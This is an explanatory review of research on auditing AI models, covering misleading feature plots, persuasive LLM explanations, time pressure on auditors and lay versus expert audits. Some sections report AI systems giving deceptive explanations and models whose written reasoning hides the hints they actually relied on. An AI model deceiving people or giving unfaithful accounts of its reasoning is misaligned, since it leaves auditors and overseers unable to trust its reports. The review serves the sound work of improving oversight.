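Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated a hiring process in which age helped applicants of one gender and hurt those of the other. They recommend examining characteristics in combination rather than one at a time. An auditor can plot the effect of age with separate lines for men and women, or one line for each applicant, and see whether the lines cross.

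Splitting the plot doesn't solve every problem. One of Hansen and Loftus's models used only work experience, which in their simulation depended partly on gender. A plot of that model's inputs can't show gender. The training data also represented the genders unevenly, since 63% of one gender had applied for the job but only 23% of the other. An auditor with the same data would know nothing about the people who never applied. Hansen and Loftus doubt that methods which only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can support a high-stakes audit unless the auditor knows where the data came from. They tested the methods by simulation, without human auditors, so their results show what the plots can hide but not how often they mislead people.

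Partial dependence plots, like the common shortcut for computing SHAP scores, include people who couldn't exist, such as 20-year-olds with 25 years of work experience. The model's scores for these people may be close to arbitrary, but they count as much in the average as everyone else's. A steep rise at one end of a plot might come entirely from these cases. The auditor can check how many real people have each combination of values and ignore the parts of the plot where there are hardly any.

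Changing only the district on an application, as advised, also creates a person unlike anyone in the data. That is fine if the auditor wants to know which feature the model uses, and it may be the only way to find out. But if the auditor wants to know how the model will treat real applicants, an average that includes impossible ones is a poor guide.

### Persuasive explanations from language models

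Language models write explanations in ordinary prose, which anyone can follow and which can sound just as convincing when it is wrong.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then saw an AI system's verdict, with or without a written explanation, and could change their rating. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. False explanations also shifted people's beliefs more than honest ones did, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

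When given false explanations, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline believed false headlines slightly more than others did. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the stated reason wouldn't have supported the verdict even if it were true. This suggests a simple check for auditors, asking whether the reason given would justify the conclusion if it were true. The check can't catch a false reason that does support the conclusion.

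Checking the facts is hard. The researchers had guidance from a professional fact-checker but still mislabeled one example in the paper. They listed the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange.

The explanations came from GPT-3, an old model, and the researchers kept only the better ones. More recent experiments have used explanations that weren't written to deceive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. Three-quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

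None of the explanation styles significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase seemed to come from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it overblown. An auditor who watches only for pushy language could therefore miss neutral explanations that increase reliance on the AI.

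*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether a different kind of explanation would help. The study divided 125 people into five groups and gave them science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers by an AI model, half of which were wrong.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
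|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

Palod and colleagues found that the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument also raised acceptance of correct answers much more than of wrong ones. These results are a little more favorable to such explanations than the paper's conclusion that one-sided arguments and reasoning persuade people whether or not the answer is right.

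Only explanations that argued both for and against the answer clearly improved both figures. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is around 7 points, as large as the improvement over showing the answer alone. Asking a model for the case against its own answer is easy and seems worth trying, though this weak result is the only evidence for it so far.

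### Reading a model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors often read it to learn why a model did something. This reasoning can lead sensibly to the answer without showing how the model reached it, just as the district rule predicted the lender's decisions without being the basis for them.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. The model's written steps looked like a solution, but analysis of its internal activity showed it had worked backwards from the hint. In tests of two models from early 2025 with such hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%.

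When a model's explanations rarely mention the hints its answers depend on, an auditor learns very little from finding no mention of a hint. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on a hint, and its explanations mention the hint in a quarter of those cases. Out of 100 answers, 50 depend on the hint, and the explanations for about 12 of them mention it. Of the other 88 answers, 38 still depend on it. Finding no mention therefore lowers the probability that an answer depends on the hint from 50% to only about 43%, whereas a mention is strong evidence that it does. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) similarly concludes that written reasoning is often more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

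People can also misread reasoning that did influence the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from models' reasoning about simple arithmetic problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people then tried to pick, from four sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

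One question shows why the task was so hard. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one option was an earlier sentence containing the same figure. The right answer was instead a sentence in which the model only proposed to go step by step. The figure was also in the original problem, so the model could presumably take it from there when the earlier sentence was deleted. Deleting one sentence at a time misses any information that appears twice. The low score therefore partly reflects a narrow definition of influence, but an auditor who relied on the reasoning as it appears in the text would still have predicted the model's behaviour badly.

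However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own answers generally help other language models predict what it will do next. About 7% of the explanations from leading models and about 15% of those from two small models were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the answer wrong after reading them. People may benefit less, since Hong and Roth's participants hardly became more accurate with such explanations.

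An auditor can test a particular explanation by editing the prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did. In one of their cases, a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline, apparently because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigating agent changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

Comparing one response to the original prompt with one response to an edited version isn't enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The edit also has to change only one thing, or the auditor won't know which change mattered. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version, and a full investigation with 5 to 15 edits cost roughly one or two dollars. They treated only the measured effects of the edits as established. The written explanations were often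 compelling, but they expected many to be partly wrong or to leave out an important cause.

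## Whether more time and more expertise make auditors more accurate

Checking whether an explanation is misleading takes time. An auditor may run out of time because of a deadline, or may stop early, satisfied with what the tools show. A longer deadline helps only an auditor who would use the extra time. The practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' experiment who had ready-made plots chose to stop early, so more time would probably have changed little for them.

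Nobody appears to have tested how much time matters by giving auditors the same models, some with planted faults, and randomly assigning them either two hours or ten. The person who correctly classified five models in two hours was not compared with anyone who had more or less time. The available experiments set deadlines for people making decisions with an AI system's help, and separate research examines what financial auditors do when their budgets are tight.

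### Logic puzzles against a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The screen showed everything they needed, including each alien's symptoms and its own set of rules. Some rules led from symptoms to further symptoms (for example, slurred speech and bloating together lead to a fast heart rate) and others led to a medicine, so participants had to chain them together. The best medicine scored 1, a second that fitted fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and the others scored 0.

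An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also named a symptom that supported its choice. Some participants saw this advice together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of advice up front, advice afterwards and no advice, and a smaller group never got any.

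Two timers created time pressure. One counted down the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, turning red at zero and continuing into negative numbers. People who answered before seeing the advice then had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. Nobody had to stop when the time for a puzzle ran out.

In a first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. After working with timers, they kept up much the same pace without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. (Removing a deadline halfway through an audit might likewise do little to slow auditors down.) Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without any.

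| Advice | Accuracy: no timers / timers | Seconds per puzzle: no timers / timers | Bad advice followed: no timers / timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | |
| Shown with the puzzle | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Random mixture | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

The last column shows the study's measure of overreliance, the share of cases in which people gave the AI's answer when a better one existed. Without advice, people with timers took about half as long and were 15 points less accurate. With advice, timers hardly reduced accuracy, but people who saw the advice up front followed bad advice much more often. Having to answer first kept overreliance down to 44% but added 14 seconds per puzzle. Without timers, the three forms of advice did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed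 or overreliance.

Accuracy stayed high because the AI was usually right, so copying it was a reasonable way to save time. Copying could be dangerous in an audit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are faulty and a tool misses 40 of them but raises no false alarms. An auditor who copied the tool would judge 96% of the models correctly but approve 40 faulty ones.

These participants were solving puzzles with AI help, not auditing a model. An auditor has to decide which tests to run, rarely has all the relevant facts on one screen, and may never learn whether the verdict was right. The effect sizes and the 60-second timescale therefore shouldn't be expected to carry over to auditing. But auditors, like these participants, probably accept a conclusion already in front of them more readily when hurried, including a tool's report that a model has no fault.

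### Later experiments with deadlines

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to each judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, workers answered alone, saw an AI system's verdict, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on half the reviews. One group saw no explanation for the verdict, another saw words highlighted by LIME, and the third saw a written explanation from ChatGPT. For a third of the reviews, workers earned a bonus for a correct answer only if they gave it within 30 seconds.

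The time limit lowered accuracy slightly. In the groups with explanations, people became less likely to correct their own mistakes after good advice and less likely to stick with a right answer after bad advice. The drop was significant only with ChatGPT's explanations. Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to people relying more on the AI when rushed, and some participants reported doing so. But someone who copied the AI would have corrected more of their own mistakes. It seems more likely that rushed people became worse at telling good advice from bad.

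The participants averaged about 20 seconds per review under the 30-second limit and 30 seconds with no limit. An imposed time limit can evidently make people choose to stop before they reach it.

On another third of the reviews, participants lost money for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they may have had little to discover in the extra time. The alien puzzles were different because anyone who kept working through the rules could reach the best answer. This suggests that more time will help an auditor who can query the model and run new tests more than it will help one who can only keep looking at the same chart.

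Professionals are also susceptible. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate what percentage of cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images without AI help and, at least two weeks later, judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points unaided to 11.7 with the AI, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Everyone did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

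A common genetic test needs samples with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. Although the AI made estimates more accurate on average, in the 560 assisted judgments people moved from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times and from the correct side to the wrong side 38 times. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since people don't give the same estimate every time, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how many.

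The 38 wrongly overturned judgments are about 7% of the total, and the rate was the same with and without the countdown. That figure understates the risk, because the total includes images on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

The countdown increased people's reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. If a pathologist's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, this increase would move the final estimate by about one percentage point. When people wrongly changed sides, their average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4 points), but there were only 19 such cases in each condition.

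### Tight budgets in financial auditing

These experiments lasted seconds or minutes, but an audit can take weeks. Financial auditors work on that longer timescale, usually with a budget of hours for each part of the job. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996) used data from practising auditors and found that dysfunctional behaviour increased sharply as they came to see their budgets as unattainable. This behaviour includes signing off a step without finishing it, accepting a client's weak explanation, and working hours without recording them.

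Leaving hours unrecorded doesn't necessarily make the current audit worse, but it hides the problem from whoever sets the next budget. Signing off unfinished work is more serious, because the file shows a check that never took place. A model auditor could do much the same by running a fairness tool on one convenient pair of groups and reporting that the model had passed. A reviewer might miss this more easily than a skipped step in a financial audit, because model audits have few agreed steps.

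Part of the link between tight budgets and corner-cutting may arise because auditors who have cut corners have a reason to describe their budgets as impossible. *Time Pressure, Training Activities and Dysfunctional Auditor Behaviour*, which studied small firms, notes that auditors can also respond to pressure by working harder or asking for more time. It suggests that some corner-cutting may come from a lack of competence. An auditor who accepts a weak explanation because they can't tell it is weak won't do better with a bigger budget. *Work stress time budget pressure and audit sustainable process and quality* finds that time pressure lowers audit quality by increasing stress rather than directly, so the same deadline could affect two auditors quite differently.

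Even a fairly generous time limit may not be enough. In the November 2026 study by Shenoy and colleagues, 25 people had 90 minutes per case to audit research records rather than models, and their AUROC of 0.59 was not significantly better than chance.

### What different kinds of expertise reveal

Suppose a city uses a model to decide who gets public housing first. A machine-learning engineer might notice that the test data contains copies of the training data. A housing officer might see that the model treats people staying with relatives as adequately housed. An applicant who uses a wheelchair might ask why the form never mentions stairs. Each could examine the model for a long time and still miss what the others would notice immediately.

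Professional experience seems to change how people use AI advice. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, people with more years in pathology relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, so the gap between the least and most experienced was roughly three times the effect of the countdown. However, only two participants had less than five years of experience, and relying less on the AI doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, because some of the advice they ignore will be good. People who felt more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more.

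There is better evidence that people without technical training can find faults in a working system. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues had 17 non-technical people examine Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic a comment is. A proper audit requires comparing thousands of the program's scores with one's own judgment, which volunteers are unlikely to do by hand.

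IndieLabel, a tool described in Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), reduces the auditor's work. The auditor first rates about 20 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel then uses individual ratings from the system's training data to predict how the same person would rate a much larger set. The auditor picks a topic, looks at comments where the system's ratings differ from their predicted ones, and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

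The participants found problems that expert audits had already identified. They also reported others that had received little attention, such as the program's failure to flag veiled hate and its tendency to flag slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. They drew on their own experience and that of their communities. An outsider might not know that a community uses a slur for itself.

The auditors disagreed about some content. For example, some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. As with other real systems, there was no complete list of faults, so no one could calculate what share of them the auditors found. The predicted ratings can also introduce errors, because an apparent disagreement between the auditor and the system might mean only that IndieLabel predicted the auditor's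 opinion wrongly. Reading the comments before reporting them helps auditors catch these errors.

A much larger survey supports the idea that experience affects what people notice, or at least what they object to. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic, as were young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+. These groups may recognise hostility that others miss, or they may have a lower threshold for calling something toxic. The survey can't separate these explanations, because that would require an agreed answer for each comment and people disagree about what counts as toxic.

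### What community auditors notice and overlook

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary people can anticipate the harms of government AI. The study covered 13 systems, including ones for allocating housing, detecting immigration fraud and monitoring students' performance. Each of the 110 participants assessed up to three systems from written descriptions. They rated how risky a mistake would be, said what the system might fail to consider, and chose from a list the groups it might harm.

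On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave immigration fraud detection an average risk rating of 4.33 and a system for optimising renewable energy 3.20. Their ratings also rose with the severity scores that the researchers had assigned, but only by 0.14 points for each step on the five-point severity scale. Going from the lowest severity score to the highest would therefore raise the risk rating by less than 0.6 points.

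In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one group that the researchers expected, but on average they named only about 52% of the expected groups. The first measure is easier to meet because one obvious group was enough, even if a participant missed all the others. Participants identified more than 86% of the cases in which the researchers expected harm by race or national origin, 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status. Every response about vaccine distribution and housing named an expected group, compared with 30% of responses about a system that evaluates educational content.

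The researchers wrote the answer key, so an answer that didn't match it wasn't necessarily wrong. Some participants chose sexual orientation or veteran status, which weren't in the key for any scenario, and they may have thought of a harm the researchers had missed. Participants also never used the systems, so the study measures how well people anticipate harm from a description. This is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't show whether they could find a fault in a working model.

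The study also gives little support to the idea that personal background determines what people notice. Gender, age, income, education and membership of a minority group had no significant association with the risk ratings. But the sample was small. The researchers had also first shown everyone a video about AI bias and a worked example by a fictional social worker, which may have made their answers more alike.

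Lay auditors can also see a disparity clearly and decide it doesn't matter. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had AI agents play people of different races, gender identities and political views and choose between two actions in everyday situations. The researchers kept the cases in which agents playing different groups behaved significantly differently. They showed 500 US adults pairs drawn from 306 of these cases and asked which case in each pair should come first in a review of AI bias.

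In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that the AI made women seem frightened, while another thought it "definitely fits" that a woman would do this. Across the written explanations, participants tended to dismiss a disparity when it seemed realistic to them, and some judged realism by their own stereotypes. When agents playing men called caregivers more often than agents playing women did, one participant decided the numbers must be wrong because women pay more attention to children.

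The size of a disparity barely affected how much priority people gave it for race or gender, though it had some effect for political views. People gave more priority to serious situations and to cases where every agent in a group made the same choice. A fairness metric would not capture some of these considerations, such as whether a stereotype is insulting. It would also count large gaps that people excused because they seemed plausible.

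### No direct comparison of experts and lay people

These studies provide only indirect evidence that experts find technical faults and lay people find social ones. Lam and colleagues compared their participants' reports with expert audits from earlier years, which had different aims and methods. Jackson and colleagues compared community members with an answer key. Alexander and colleagues had no expert group, so they can't show whether machine-learning researchers would have been less willing to accept a familiar stereotype.

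Nobody appears to have given experts and lay people the same model, tools and time, planted several kinds of fault, and counted what each group found. Such an experiment would also need sound models, since a group that reports more problems may just be more willing to report them. The faults could include a duplicated feature, an implausible medical rule and an insulting mistranslation, because using only the duplicated feature would favor engineers.

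Studies have identified some of what each group misses. Lay participants in Goyal and colleagues' loan study overlooked bias that worked through women's colleges, and Jackson and colleagues' participants often left out age and parental status. Most of the data scientists in the census exercise missed faults in the data itself, despite their technical training. Lam and colleagues argue that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of, and the reclaimed slurs are an example of one they hadn't pursued much. These studies didn't test mixed teams, though it is reasonable to expect such teams to find more problems.

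### Remedies for haste and blind spots

Forming a judgment before seeing the tool's output has the most direct experimental support. In the alien puzzles, it made people with timers less likely to follow bad advice, but their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Answering before seeing the advice may help some people much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often copied bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. On hard puzzles with timers, this group's accuracy was about 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The other participants did about equally well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. This comparison was exploratory and used only the people who got a mixture of advice. A short personality questionnaire didn't reliably predict who would copy, so to find out, a manager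 would have to observe how auditors handle a few cases with known answers.

Answering before seeing the tool's output doesn't fully protect people from the effects of time pressure. Everyone in Haduong and Smith's experiment answered first, and the time limit still made their decisions slightly worse. Showing the output less often may not help either. Without timers, participants who got advice on only some of the alien puzzles were more likely to copy bad advice shown before they answered than participants who got advice on every puzzle.

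An auditor could do the equivalent by writing down the suspected faults, the planned tests and a provisional verdict before opening an explanation or an automated report. This takes little effort, and anyone reviewing the audit could see whether the tool had changed the auditor's mind. No experiment has yet tested this practice in model audits.

A second auditor can help in different ways depending on how the two verdicts are combined. Suppose that a second, equally good auditor, who makes independent mistakes, joins the imaginary one with a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate. With 10 faulty models among 1,000, as before, the expected results are:

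| When to flag a model | Faulty models flagged (of 10) | Sound models flagged (of 990) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor flags it | 6 | 198 | 3% |
| Either of two auditors flags it | 8.4 | 356 | 2% |
| Both auditors flag it | 3.6 | 40 | 8% |

If the aim is to miss as few faults as possible, a flag from either of two auditors should lead to more tests. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms by four-fifths but misses most of the faulty models. Both rules work less well if the auditors tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they read the same misleading explanation. The second auditor should therefore start without the first one's notes or charts.

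On the pairs of cases that Alexander and colleagues used to measure agreement, people made the same choice only 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Yet when the researchers combined all 8,010 choices, 70 of the 306 cases stood out as clearly higher or lower in priority, compared with about 17 expected from random choices. Combining judgments averages out individual quirks, but it can't remove a stereotype that most of the crowd shares. Gender cases received the lowest priority overall, including one in which every agent playing a non-binary person refused a preprinted name tag. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend keeping dissenting opinions alongside the ranking and including people from the groups concerned.

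Checklists are the easiest remedy to introduce but have the weakest evidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a checklist of affected communities might raise the share of groups people identify from 52% towards 100%, but they didn't test one. Their participants missed about half of the expected groups even though they were choosing from a list. A checklist might work better if it required an answer for each group, such as one way the system could harm older people and one test that would reveal it. That would take longer to complete, and a hurried auditor could still fill it in without running the tests.
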